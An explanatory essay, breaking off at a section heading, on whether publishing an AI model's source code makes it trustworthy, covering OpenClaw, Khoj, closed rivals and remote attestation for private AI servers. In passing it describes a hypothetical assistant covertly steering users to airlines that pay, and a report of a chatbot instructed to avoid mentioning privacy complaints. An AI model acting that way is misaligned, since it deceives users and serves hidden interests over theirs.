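# Whether open-source code makes a personal AI assistant trustworthy to its users

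## What a personal AI assistant is made of, and which parts its source code shows

A personal AI assistant is a program, built on a language model, that holds a user's private data and acts for them. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, it reads the user's mail, files and calendar, and sends messages, books flights or edits documents itself. This requires a level of access that most people would give to very few human helpers.

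Some makers publish their assistant's source code, the program text that developers write, under an open-source licence, which lets anyone read, change, run and share it. They argue that this is enough for users to trust the assistant, because anyone can inspect what it does with users' data. The strength of this argument depends on how much of the assistant the published code contains. Most open-source assistants are wrappers, which pass requests to a model that another company makes or runs. The assistant's published code does not include that model.

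### OpenClaw and two closed assistants

OpenClaw is the most prominent open-source assistant. According to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, it is free software that lets an existing AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, run commands and handle files on the user's computer. Peter Steinberger, a software developer, built it under the name Clawdbot. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns, he renamed it Moltbot and then, a few days later in early 2026, OpenClaw. Many other developers have since built similar programs. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists thirty, some of them small enough to run on an old phone.

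In February 2026 Steinberger joined OpenAI to work on personal agents, and *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the project would move to an independent foundation. That foundation is now a US non-profit with paid staff. OpenClaw's announcement says the foundation exists to keep the program open and independent under the MIT licence, which places almost no limits on reuse, and describes the project as neutral ground for every model and every lab. It also says that Steinberger still makes the technical decisions while working at OpenAI, and it names OpenAI as a major donor. OpenAI has committed to keeping the project open, but the person who decides what goes into the code works for one of the companies whose models the code can call.

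Two large companies released closed assistants in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud, which also stores the user's data and login details. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent* reports that Meta modelled it on OpenClaw. Muse's underlying model, Muse Spark, is proprietary, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). OpenAI's rival product, Dots, runs on its GPT-6 Astra model. At launch, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that every Dot works from a separate computer and browser in the cloud and that plugins can link it to over 4,000 apps. In December, OpenAI extended Dots to a cheaper subscription, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026).

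Meta says that Muse checks with the user before it sends an e-mail or makes a purchase, and that a separate program called Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. OpenAI lets users of Dots write rules that require approval for particular actions or block them. Users can watch these safeguards operate but cannot read the code that implements them. The argument for open source depends on the fact that OpenClaw users can read the code for its safeguards.

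### One e-mail, from request to reply

Suppose a user self-hosts OpenClaw, which means running it on a machine they control, in this case a small computer at home. They have connected it to WhatsApp and an email account and chosen Claude as the model. While out, they ask the assistant over WhatsApp to answer Priya's email about Thursday and say that three o'clock is fine.

The message first passes through the chat app and the servers of the company behind it, which in WhatsApp's case is Meta. It then reaches OpenClaw's gateway on the home computer, the part of the local program that keeps the chat connections open and matches each incoming message to a conversation. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, the gateway converts messages from every app into one common format, turns voice notes into text, and handles the messages in a conversation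 one at a time, so that two processed at once cannot corrupt the record.

Next, OpenClaw writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions sent to the model along with the user's words, because the model has no information about this user beyond what the program sends. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the program assembles a new prompt for every run. Fixed sections cover the available tools, a short safety reminder, the time zone and details of the computer. The program normally adds files from the user's own disk below these sections, including one that sets the assistant's personality, one that describes the user and one that holds the assistant's long-term memory. The default limits are 12,000 characters per file and 60,000 in total. A request about a single e-mail can therefore carry several pages about the user's preferences, relationships and current projects.

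The system prompt also lists the assistant's skills. A skill is an add-on, often written by a stranger, that gives the assistant a new ability, such as working with a particular mail service. The list contains only each skill's name, a short description and a file location, and the model can load the full instructions when it needs them. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, point out that a third-party skill brings outside logic into the assistant and can influence its reasoning and permissions. Someone who has read all of OpenClaw's code may still not have read the skills a given user has installed.

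The program then sends the whole bundle over the internet to the model provider, the company whose servers run the model. These servers run the trained model on the text to produce an output, a step called inference, and send the output back. The model's weights, usually many billions of learned numbers, determine how it responds. With a closed model such as Claude, users can inspect neither the weights nor the software on the provider's servers.

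The model has not yet received Priya's e-mail, so its first output will probably be a request to use a tool that searches the mailbox. The local program carries out the search, adds Priya's message to the bundle and calls the provider again. The model can then draft a reply and request the tool that sends mail. The local program sends the reply, confirms this over WhatsApp and saves a record of the exchange. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* gives the order of a run as intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming (passing the output back as it arrives) and persistence. This one short errand has involved several calls to the provider and has sent it both the user's data and the words of Priya, who may not know that the assistant exists.

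| Part | Who controls it | Does published code show it? | What remains unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | The company that runs it | Only OpenClaw's connection to it | What the company keeps about the messages |
| Local program | The user, who installs and updates it | Yes | Whether the installed copy matches the published code |
| Stored memory | The user | Yes, how the program writes and loads it; the contents are on the user's disk | What becomes of the copies sent to the provider |
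| Skills | Their authors, and the user who installs them | Not OpenClaw's own code; the user can open the skill's files | What any outside service behind a skill does |
| System prompt | OpenClaw's developers and the user | Mostly | Text that other software adds later |
| Network call | The local program, following the user's settings | Yes, including what it sends and where | Everything after the data arrives |
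| Provider's servers | The model provider | No | Storage, access by staff, and which model really answers |
| Weights | The model's maker | No | How training shaped the model's behaviour |
| Returned action | The model proposes it; the local program carries it out | Yes, for the tools and checks | Why the model proposed this action |

Two rows need qualification. The first is the system prompt, because OpenClaw's public code may not show all the text that the model receives. OpenClaw's developers publish the code that writes the prompt, along with sample prompts for one common set-up, in which OpenClaw reaches an OpenAI model through Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. They caution that these samples are not an exact copy of what OpenAI receives, because Codex can add instructions, memories and other context after OpenClaw has handed over the request. A reader who wants the full text would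 have to follow the request through Codex as well, and even then could not see what happens on the server.

Some safety measures in the code restrict the actions the model returns, while others only try to influence them. OpenClaw describes the safety wording in its system prompt as advisory, meaning that it guides the model but does not enforce anything. Firm limits come from ordinary code in the local program, such as a list of permitted tools, a requirement that the user approve certain commands, or a sandbox that isolates the assistant from the rest of the computer. The user can switch these off. Both kinds of measure may appear in the same repository, but a reader can learn what the assistant cannot do only from the code that enforces limits.

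Openness works best for memory. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* explains that the assistant remembers by writing plain text files to the user's disk, and that "there is no hidden state". The user can open, correct or delete these files. This assurance covers only the assistant's own memory, not anything the provider may have stored from earlier requests.

### Four things that "open" can mean

People who call an assistant open may have any of four properties in mind, and the presence of one does not guarantee the others.

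OpenClaw's program is open source, whichever model the user connects to it. A model has open weights if anyone can download its learned numbers and run them, even if the training data and training code are not public. Such a model can run without its maker's involvement, but people can't read its weights as they would read code to find out what the model will do when it receives a particular e-mail.

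A public system prompt shows outsiders the model's standing instructions, and so what its makers want from it, though the model may not follow them. Self-hosting is about which machine runs the software and who controls that machine. It does not depend on the licence, since people have long run closed programs on their own computers, and an open-source program can run on someone else's server.

The assistant in the example has open-source code and a largely public system prompt, and its user hosts it at home, but its model has closed weights and runs elsewhere. The chipmaker NVIDIA offers an alternative, NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw together with NVIDIA's open Nemotron models so that the whole assistant can run on the user's own hardware without calling an outside provider.

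One of these properties can easily get credit for the benefits of another. Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*, writes that open source safeguards privacy, most obviously because users can make local copies of models and run them themselves. This privacy comes from running the model locally. The licence makes that possible, but a user who sends requests to the same open model on a company's servers still gives that company the text. OpenClaw's foundation invites a similar confusion when it promises personal AI that runs on the user's machine and "answers to you and you alone", because in the common set-up the program runs on the user's machine but the model runs elsewhere.

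The term "open source" also has a stricter meaning for AI. In 2024, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. It requires that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must release the parameters (the weights and other settings), the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

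The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lets developers withhold training data that they cannot share, provided that they describe where the data came from and how they selected and processed them. It argues that training data are not equivalent to source code because, although they matter for studying a model, researchers do not necessarily use them to modify one. That reasoning suits a definition meant to protect the freedom to build on other people's work. It is less helpful to someone who wants to check a model for hidden behaviour, because a substantially equivalent model trained from the description may not share that behaviour.

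This definition applies the same requirements to a model or a set of weights as to a whole system, so a model whose maker releases only the weights has open weights but is not open source. OpenClaw is open-source software, but OpenClaw combined with Claude is not an open-source AI system under this definition.

### Trusted and trustworthy

A user who gives an assistant the password to a mail account trusts it, but this does not make the assistant trustworthy, however many people use it. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes trust as an attitude of the person who trusts and trustworthiness as a property of whoever or whatever is trusted. To be trustworthy is to deserve trust for a particular task or range of tasks.

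Manzini and colleagues divide trustworthiness into competence, which is the ability to do what the assistant is supposed to do, and alignment with the user's values and interests. An assistant that sends a reply to the wrong person fails on competence. As an example of failed alignment, they imagine a user who believes an assistant books holidays according to the user's preferences, when its developers designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access. The flights may still be good, and the user might never notice the favouritism.

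Both conditions also apply to the people behind the assistant, who need the skill to build it well and the motives and commitments to build it in the user's interest. Some philosophers object that trust is the wrong word for any relationship with a machine, which has no motives and can only be more or less reliable. One reply that the paper discusses is that trust in a technology can derive from trust in those who design, develop and check it. With a wrapper, those people belong to more than one organisation. The paper mentions in a footnote that one company may develop a model that another turns into an application. OpenClaw also has volunteer contributors and people who write skills.

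The paper also links trust to evidence. It defines trust as justified when the evidence available to the user gives good reason to think the assistant trustworthy, and the more evidence a person has, the less they need to rely on trust at all. Published code is evidence, and three questions that a user might ask help to establish what it is evidence of.

The first question is where the user's data goes. OpenClaw's code can show that Priya's e-mail goes to the chosen provider and, if the installed copy matches the published code, that the program sends it nowhere else. The code does not show what the provider does with the e-mail.

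The answer to the second question, "what will it do in my name?", depends partly on the tools and limits in the local program, which anyone can read. It also depends on the model's choices within those limits, which nobody can predict just by inspecting it. These choices may also change if the provider alters the model without notice.

The third question is whose interests the assistant serves. Suppose it steers its user towards airlines that pay for this. If the developers wrote that preference into the local program, any competent reader of the code could find and remove it. But if the preference came from the model's training, or from an instruction added on the provider's servers, reading every line of the assistant's code would not reveal it.

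## The view that published code is what earns trust

Khoj is an assistant that works from a user's own notes and documents. Its makers' essay, *Personal AI must be open-source*, presents one of the boldest cases for open source. They wrote, "There's no need for trust, because the code is fully available," since anyone can check it and run a private copy.

The essay dates from early 2024, just after Google suspended the image generator in its Gemini assistant. Users had found that Gemini kept producing pictures of non-white people whatever they asked for, and Khoj's makers traced this to an instruction in Google's system prompt. They objected that Google had chosen values for its users without their knowledge. Around the same time, some users thought ChatGPT was getting worse and blamed a system prompt that had grown too long, while OpenAI blamed a chip configuration error. Khoj's makers did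 not claim to know who was right, but argued that closed software will always cause this kind of suspicion because outsiders cannot check the explanation they receive.

Khoj publishes its system prompts. Its makers say researchers should be able to test how an assistant deals with its users, and users should be able to verify its behaviour easily and keep running it even if the company behind it fails.

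Steinberger, OpenClaw's founder, makes a different claim, that openness is "how we get to safe at all." In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on OpenClaw's website, he concedes that nothing that can run tools, hold passwords and install plugins is safe by default, but he argues that OpenClaw improved quickly because strangers could see its faults and companies that used it helped to fix them.

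In *The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability* (September 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues that the systems people depend on should be both open and verifiable. Publishing the code is not enough if nobody can check which program a machine has loaded, because its operator can publish one program and run another. Verification is also weak without openness, since users who verify a secret program learn only that it has not changed.

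All three positions draw on the ideas of Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement in 1983. He uses "free" to mean liberty, not price, and notes that open-source code is nearly always free in this sense. He explains in *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* that users control a program only if they are free to run it as they wish, study and change its source code, and share both exact and modified copies. Being able to run and change the program gives each user individual control. Being able to share copies lets a group of users control it together, which matters for people who will never change the code themselves.

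### The argument and its four mechanisms

Combined, these writers' claims make an argument with seven steps:

1. A personal assistant holds private data and acts in its user's name, so whoever controls the program has power over the user.
2. Users should not have to take the maker's word for how it uses that power.
3. Published code lets outsiders see what the program does with the data (inspection).
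4. A maker who knows that outsiders may read the code has a reason to behave well (deterrence).
5. Outsiders can find faults in the code and fix them (repair).
6. Users who lose confidence in the maker can copy the project or host it themselves (exit).
7. Users of an open-source assistant therefore have no need to trust its maker.

Most people who want help with their e-mail cannot read code, so they have to rely on someone else to inspect it. A researcher, security firm or journalist has to read the program and publish what they find, and the news has to reach the user. This works very well for some claims. According to OpenClaw's website, an installed copy by default sends the foundation nothing but a daily check for new versions, which users can turn off. A single programmer who found a second transmission in the code could publicly refute this for every user. Users can also ask an AI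 model to read the code, though they then have to trust the model's reading.

Users have to do even less to benefit from deterrence, which works if the maker merely believes that somebody might look at the code. Stallman argues that control over a program tempts its developer to mistreat the people who use it, and he points to a directory that listed around 600 malicious features in proprietary software as of April 2023. Campaigners against proprietary software compiled that directory, and without a matching count for free software it cannot show how much openness deters misconduct. Deterrence is still plausible, at least for misconduct that would show in the code, but a maker who wanted to cheat would have good reason to do it on a server instead.

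OpenClaw's foundation also argues that it has no reason to steer users anywhere because it has nothing to sell, and it calls the program "nobody's business model". This may be a good reason to trust the foundation, but it depends on the foundation's finances and legal form rather than on the code being public. A company with a lot to sell could publish the same code under the same licence.

Ordinary users receive repairs as updates, without knowing that anything was wrong. The project's maintainers and, increasingly, other companies make these repairs. Steinberger reports that NVIDIA contributed engineering time, that the Chinese technology company Tencent added full-time maintainers, and that OpenAI supplied a tool for finding security flaws. Khoj's *10000 Stars Later* gives a similar account of a smaller project, whose early users were largely hackers and developers and so could report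 problems and contribute fixes sooner.

The people who do the repairs also influence what gets repaired. By Steinberger's account, most of OpenClaw's hardening addressed dangers that arise when several people share an assistant, which most users never face. The team did this work because companies now run OpenClaw that way, and it accepted that some features would get worse for people with a single machine at home. Those home users did not set the priorities, though they still gained some protection.

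Maintainers may also lack the capacity to review everything. OpenClaw's maintainers had to sort through more than a thousand security reports in under four months, and Steinberger complains that the security industry rewards people for disclosing flaws and not for fixing them. apenwarr (2026), in *Web Summit Vancouver 2026*, observes that AI now finds bugs and writes fixes faster than people can review them, and proposes that AI do the reviewing as well. If that happens, people will read fewer of the changes to an open-source program before they reach users.

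### Exit, and the end of Khoj's cloud

Users can leave the maker by hosting the program themselves or by switching to a fork, which is a copy of the project that someone else develops separately. People who cannot read code depend on others to create a fork, but they can switch to it once a capable group maintains it. Even if nobody forks the project, the possibility may restrain the maker, because users it drives away could move to a rival with the same program.

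Khoj has tested this mechanism in practice. In 2023 its makers opened a paid cloud service for people who could not afford to run models on their own machines. Radchenko, a contributor to the note-taking software Org mode, raised the service with Stallman as a hard case in *Collaborative training of Libre LLMs* (2023) and asked how a community could improve a shared model without depending on someone's server.

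Stallman (2023) replied in *Collaborative training of Libre LLMs* that users who cannot move their work off a server are "in effect prisoners" of it, and that whoever keeps them there will be tempted to mistreat them. People who modify a model on one platform must therefore be able to copy their version to any other platform that can run it.

In *Collaborative training of Libre LLMs*, Khoj's co-founder Solanky (2023) answered that this was not enough, because AI systems improve by learning from the data their use generates. A community that wants better open models therefore also needs to share that data. Whoever runs the server would first have to get users' consent and remove sensitive details. For a personal assistant, sharing data brings the movement's aims of better open models and user privacy into conflict, because the records most useful for improving the assistant are also the ones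 its users would least want to publish.

The service closed in April 2026. The founders, Saba and Debanjum (2026), explained in *Khoj Cloud Has Been Sunset* that a subscription service with many hand-built connections to other software had proved hard to scale, and that the large AI companies were bringing out similar products. They added that Khoj remained fully open source and that users could still host it themselves. If the program had been closed source, its users would have lost it altogether, so the option to exit had real value here.

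The published code was less useful to the people the cloud service was meant for. Khoj's *Self-Host* requires users to install the server with Docker or pip, programmers' tools that most other people have never heard of. Users without the hardware for a local model can connect their copy to an online one, but that sends their data to another company. The founders have also turned to two new products. A self-hosted copy can outlast the company, but somebody has to keep fixing it for it to stay secure.

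### From "anyone can verify" to "no need for trust"

Khoj's makers wrote that users need not worry about hidden tricks because "being open automatically enables that." But openness only lets people verify the program. For users to have no need of trust, somebody competent must also have read the code, the code they read must be the code that runs, and that code must determine how the assistant behaves.

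Even open-source developers question whether anyone reviews published code. *Don't trust AI agents*, from OpenClaw's smaller rival NanoClaw, claims that nobody has reviewed OpenClaw's 400,000 lines of code, and that this breaks the basic premise of open-source security. NanoClaw's developer, Cohen, made the same complaint to VentureBeat. Cohen has an obvious interest in criticizing a rival, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the work companies are now doing on OpenClaw's security, even if none of them has read the whole program.

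NanoClaw's alternative is to keep the program small enough to read. Its website estimates that NanoClaw takes an afternoon to understand and OpenClaw one to two weeks. But small programs tend to grow. One of the site's pages lists NanoClaw at about 3,000 lines and another at about 29,300. Someone who cannot read code still has to trust whoever reviewed it, however small the program is. Openness moves that person's trust from the maker to the reviewers, which can be an improvement, especially if there are several reviewers with no common interest.

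Stallman himself raises the main objection on the second point, whether the code people read is the code that runs, in his essays. He coined the term "service as a software substitute" for using someone else's server to do computing that a person could in principle do with their own copy of a program. He argues in *Who does that server really serve?* that publishing the server's code does not protect users in such cases. Free programs on a server "liberate the server operator, but not the server's users", who can neither see nor change the copy that handles their data.

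In *Network Services Aren't Free or Nonfree; They Raise Other Issues*, Stallman compares the code to a recipe. Two cooks can have the same recipe, but one cook's way of cooking is not a copy of the other's. In a message to a mailing list, Stallman (2024) added that an operator may have changed the program locally, and that the service may rely on settings, scripts and data that nobody else has. He said that setting up an equivalent would take a lot of work even if every program involved were free.

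This objection applied to Khoj's cloud while it lasted, but it applies much less to a self-hosted copy. Khoj's makers said that people could run the code privately as well as verify it, and running it privately lets users control which copy runs. Stallman would also accept a rented machine if the user controls the software on it, though he notes that data is less secure there than at home. The claim that no trust is necessary is therefore strongest for skilled people who host the assistant themselves, a small share of those who might want one.

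The remaining premise, that the code decides the behaviour, fails for most open-source assistants even when an expert hosts them. The package page for Khoj lists GPT, Claude and Gemini among the models it can use. A person could read the Khoj makers' complaint about Gemini, install Khoj, and then have Gemini write the answers. Even if they read every system prompt that Khoj sends, they would not know what else had shaped those answers. Khoj's essay also calls for open models, but its claim that trust is unnecessary rests on Khoj's code, which is the same whichever model the user picks.

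The free software movement asks for more than published code. Stallman (2023) argued that a model's weights should carry a free licence whether they count as software or as data, because they are "part of the control over the system's behavior". He also rejects models that people can reach only through a server, whatever program sends the request. He regards such a service as equivalent to a proprietary program with spyware and a back door, since users must hand over their data to use it and the operator can change how it works without telling them.

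The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, argued in slides for the 2025 FOSDEM conference that a model's training data should be free, not only its weights, so that people could retrain it from scratch. The foundation acknowledged in the same slides that the parts of machine learning that are not software have no equivalent of source code. Its position on training data is stricter than the Open Source Initiative's.

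The foundation repeated the demand in 2026. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reported that, according to the foundation, users need the complete training inputs, the training settings, the trained model and the source code to control their computing. Slashdot's *Richard Stallman Critiques AI, Connected Cars, Smartphones, and DRM* reported that Stallman told an audience in January 2026 that people cannot trust anything language models generate. He does not suggest that access to all these materials would make a model's output reliable. His case for free software is about who controls a person's computing, and a program can make bad decisions even when its users fully control it.

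### Whether openness only has to beat secrecy

Defenders of open source can accept most of this and still reasonably reply that all software requires some trust, so the fair comparison is between an assistant with published code and the same assistant without it. If both send their requests to Claude, the model is equally hidden in each, but users of the open one can at least check the local program themselves or rely on others to check it.

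Stallman writes that proprietary software has no security at all against its own developer. A closed assistant may protect its users well against criminals, but without published code they have no comparable way to check the company that built it. Blankvoort similarly argues that the owners of closed models can offer no easily verifiable guarantee that conversations stay private. Published code is an imperfect check, but it is better than none, and it also benefits users who never read it.

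The most serious recent challenge to this reply came from Cal.com, a scheduling software company that had championed open source for five years. In April 2026 it closed the code of its main product. Pumfleet explained in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* that AI can now scan a public codebase systematically for weaknesses, so publishing it is increasingly like giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". The company released a separate open version for hobbyists, but its production code was already different, with rewritten systems for logging in and handling data.

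Cal.com worries about outsiders breaking into the servers that hold its customers' data, while Stallman worries about the developer. Keeping code secret may well slow outsiders down, but it gives users no protection from the developer. A personal assistant exposes its users to both dangers, so neither argument alone settles the question.

Keeping the code secret also protects a self-hosted assistant less than it protects a service like Cal.com's. Every user has a copy of the program, so an attacker can get one and examine it even without the source code. If the code is open, defenders can use the same AI tools on it as attackers, and outsiders can fix flaws as well as exploit them. Whether openness makes users safer from criminals depends on whether fixes reach them before attacks do.

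Even where the reply succeeds, it supports a weaker claim than Khoj's makers made. Someone choosing between two otherwise similar assistants has good reason to prefer the open one. But a person deciding whether to give any assistant their e-mail password needs to know whether it deserves that much trust, and an open assistant can deserve more trust than a closed rival without deserving that much.

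## The view that the running system must prove what it is running

Some engineers accept the case for publishing code but think publication alone is not enough. In their view, source code is evidence about what happens to a user's e-mail only if something shows that the machine handling the e-mail is running that code. Stallman and Buterin both raised this problem. Several companies have tried to solve it with remote attestation, a signed statement from a computer's hardware identifying the software it has loaded.

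The technique is older than AI assistants. Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* describes how the messaging app Signal used it in 2017. Before checking which of a user's contacts were also on Signal, the app verified that the server was running the expected open-source code. Apple applied the idea to AI in 2024 with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac.

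### How a server proves what it has loaded

An ordinary server holds a user's text in memory, where the operator's administrators can read it. Some processors can set aside a protected area of memory, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypt it with keys that the rest of the machine never receives. Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that AI services need this protection because a server normally needs the unencrypted text to run a model on it, whereas a company that only stores files can keep them encrypted throughout.

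The protected area keeps the operator out, but the software inside it could still copy everything to the operator. The user's device therefore has to find out what that software is before it sends anything. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company last revised in October 2026, describes the process in detail. In simplified form, it has six steps:

1. The processor measures the software as it loads. It runs the files through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the program gives a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second program with the same one.
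2. The software measured first checks the hash of the next layer before loading it, and so on up to the program that handles the user's messages.
3. Software inside the protected area creates a new pair of keys. It gives out the public key and keeps the private one.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, a hash of the public key and a random number that the user's device has just sent. The signing key comes from a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
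5. The device checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker and that the random number is its own. It also checks that the measurement appears in a transparency log, a public, append-only list of released software.
6. If every check succeeds, the device encrypts the request so that only the protected area can read it, and sends it. If any check fails, it sends nothing.

The random number shows that the report is new. Without it, an attacker who had once stolen a private key could use an unprotected machine to present an old report. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed WhatsApp's system before launch and found that nothing guaranteed reports were fresh. Its review, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists this among the high-severity findings. WhatsApp now sends a new number with every connection.

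These checks need not make an assistant slow. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) ran a model inside the protected mode of an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, and found that this added negligible delay for larger models.

### One request, accepted and refused

Suppose the provider behind the user's assistant offers attestation, and the assistant is about to send Priya's e-mail to the provider. The provider has released version 12 of its server program, published it, and entered its hash, 7f3a, in the log (real hashes are dozens of characters long).

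The user's computer connects and sends the random number 5821. The server returns a signed report containing 7f3a, 5821 and the hash of a new public key. The signature traces back to the chip maker, the number matches, and 7f3a is in the log, so the computer encrypts the e-mail and sends it.

Now suppose that the provider secretly adds a line to the program that saves a copy of every request. The altered program's hash is c90e. The processor measures whatever it loads, so c90e appears in the report. The computer finds no proof that c90e is in the log and breaks off before sending any of the e-mail. The provider could try to get round this in several ways:

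| What the provider tries | What the user's computer finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changing c90e to 7f3a in the report | The signature no longer fits the report | It sends nothing |
| Reusing yesterday's report from an honest server | The random number is not 5821 | It sends nothing |
| Adding c90e to the log | Every check succeeds | It sends the e-mail |

The last attempt works because the log records programs without checking what they do. But it leaves a public record that the provider released c90e, and anyone who obtains that program can look for the added line. Because this kind of cheating can be discovered, the log helps deter it on the server, as published code does for a program that runs at home.

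### What published source adds to a hash

A hash identifies a program but does not describe it. To learn what the program with hash 7f3a does, somebody has to obtain it and examine it. If the provider releases only the binary, the compiled file that the machine runs, experts can reverse-engineer it, but this is slow and difficult. Source code is much easier to read, but readers also need to know that it produces the binary with that hash. They can check this if the provider uses a reproducible build, which compiles the same source into an identical file for everyone. Otherwise, they have to trust the provider that the source matches the binary.

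If the provider publishes neither, the log can still show when the program changed and whether a user's server is running a listed version, but this is the weak kind of verification that Buterin warned about. Without a log, the provider could approve a special version for a single user, and outsiders might never find out.

Logs offer different degrees of assurance. Willison (2024), in *11th June 2024*, quotes Apple's description of its log as "append-only and cryptographically tamper-proof". The internet company Cloudflare keeps WhatsApp's log, which Meta notes is a simple log without the Merkle tree that many transparency logs use. A Merkle tree links entries through their hashes, so outsiders can detect a deleted or rewritten entry. Without one, people who check WhatsApp's log depend more on Cloudflare to keep it honestly.

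### Four systems in late 2026

In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple says it aims to let only the user access personal data sent to its servers. Apple promised to publish the software image of every version it puts into service, and to have its devices refuse any server that cannot attest to running one of those images. According to iphonewalle (2024), Apple later released source code for selected components, along with tools that let researchers inspect each release, check the log and run the server software on a Mac. Outsiders can therefore examine all the published binaries but read only part of the source code.

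In June 2026 Apple announced that the system would also run in Google's data centres. CIO Dive (2026) reported that the purpose was to support demanding work such as complex reasoning and tool use by AI agents. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple fully controls the software wherever it runs, and that the Google-hosted version would gain its full protections gradually during a summer preview. It also promises public binaries, research tools and an updated security guide. How well outsiders can check the newer version depends on Apple keeping those promises.

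Confer is a private chatbot run by Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal. The Freedom of the Press Foundation describes it as an open-source project that encrypts conversations with a key made and stored on the user's device, and says that people "with the know-how" can check the running code. The service was still operating in November 2026. In *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'*, Constantin (2026) reports Marlinspike's claim that only users can read their chats.

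There is less outside evidence about Confer. Particle News, summarising a WIRED article, says that experts regard Confer as a leading approach to private AI but found documentation missing on its architecture, supply chain and risks. No outside audit appears to be public. Muffett's *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta* quotes Marlinspike's March 2026 announcement that he would work to build Confer's technology into Meta AI while Confer stayed independent.

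WhatsApp's Private Processing began with features that summarise unread messages and suggest wording. By May 2026 it also supported a private chat with Meta AI. *The Day the Provider* describes a planned feature that would let people consult Meta AI privately about an ongoing WhatsApp conversation. Meta commits to releasing the system's binaries, but only to "eligible researchers". Meta records hashes of the models and system prompts in the log but keeps their contents private.

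A phone can therefore confirm that the server is using a logged system prompt, but outsiders cannot read the prompt. *WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints* (Ofonagoro, 2026) gives a reason to care about this, though it is unclear whether the chatbot in that case ran on Private Processing.

The auditors Meta hired saw more than the public can. NCC Group (2025) worked mainly from source code, and its review covered the templates for the system prompts. Trail of Bits found 28 issues, and its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) says the eight most serious could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy guarantees. NCC Group found 21 more, according to heise's *Writing Help*. CyberInsider (2026) reported that Meta dealt with all of Trail of Bits' findings before release, although the public did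 not learn the details until April 2026.

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes two uses on Pixel phones, the suggestion feature Magic Cue and summaries in the Recorder app. In a technical brief, Google says its own AI chips run the models with protection "comparable to a typical TEE" (trusted execution environment). Google also says its servers attest to one another before they exchange data. The library that sets up attested connections is open source.

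NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a phased review of Google's system that began with its architecture and took 100 person-days. The review did not cover the phone apps or the underlying AMD processor platform. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the reviewers found a timing flaw that could identify users under certain conditions. The flaw was in the relay that hides users' internet addresses, and Google rated the risk low because traffic from many users would obscure the signal. Most of the public evidence about this system still comes from its launch.

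| System | What its maker publishes | Who can check it | What outsiders found | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute | All binaries, some source, a tamper-evident log | Any researcher with a Mac | A flaw that earned its finder $150,000 | In use, and expanding to Google's data centres |
| Confer | Source code | Anyone with the skill | Gaps in the documentation | In use and independent of Meta |
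| Private Processing | Binaries for approved researchers, a log kept by Cloudflare | Approved researchers; anyone can query the log | 49 issues in two audits | In use, with more features than at launch |
| Private AI Compute | Source of the connection library | Anyone, for the library; NCC Group, for much of the rest | A timing flaw that Google rated low risk | Launched on Pixel phones in November 2025 |

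The number of flaws found is a poor guide to which system is safest, because the reviews differed in scope and effort. WhatsApp's list is long partly because its auditors were able to see a lot. Apple offers the widest access to what its servers run. Confer publishes its source but has had less documented scrutiny.

### Whether the chip maker can be trusted

Attestation moves some of the user's trust from the operator to the processor's manufacturer. InfoQ (2025) quotes a commenter who objected that the manufacturer holds the keys and could share access with others, willingly or under compulsion. A manufacturer that misused its keys could certify a false report, and the user's device would accept it. Meta says that defeating its attestation would require collusion with its hardware suppliers, which it excludes from the threats it defends against.

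The usual reply is that two companies are harder to corrupt than one. Schneier says protected hardware separates who runs the chip from who secures it. If Meta wanted to read WhatsApp messages by this route, it would need help from AMD, and AMD would risk its business with every other customer that relies on the same protection.

This reply works only where the operator and the chip maker are different companies. Apple designed the chips in its original Private Cloud Compute servers, and Google designs the AI chips that run its models, so the user relies on one company for both roles. Apple's expansion adds Intel processors, Nvidia chips and a Google security chip. This reduces dependence on Apple's hardware, but a serious fault in any of these parts might expose the data.

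### Attackers who can reach the machine

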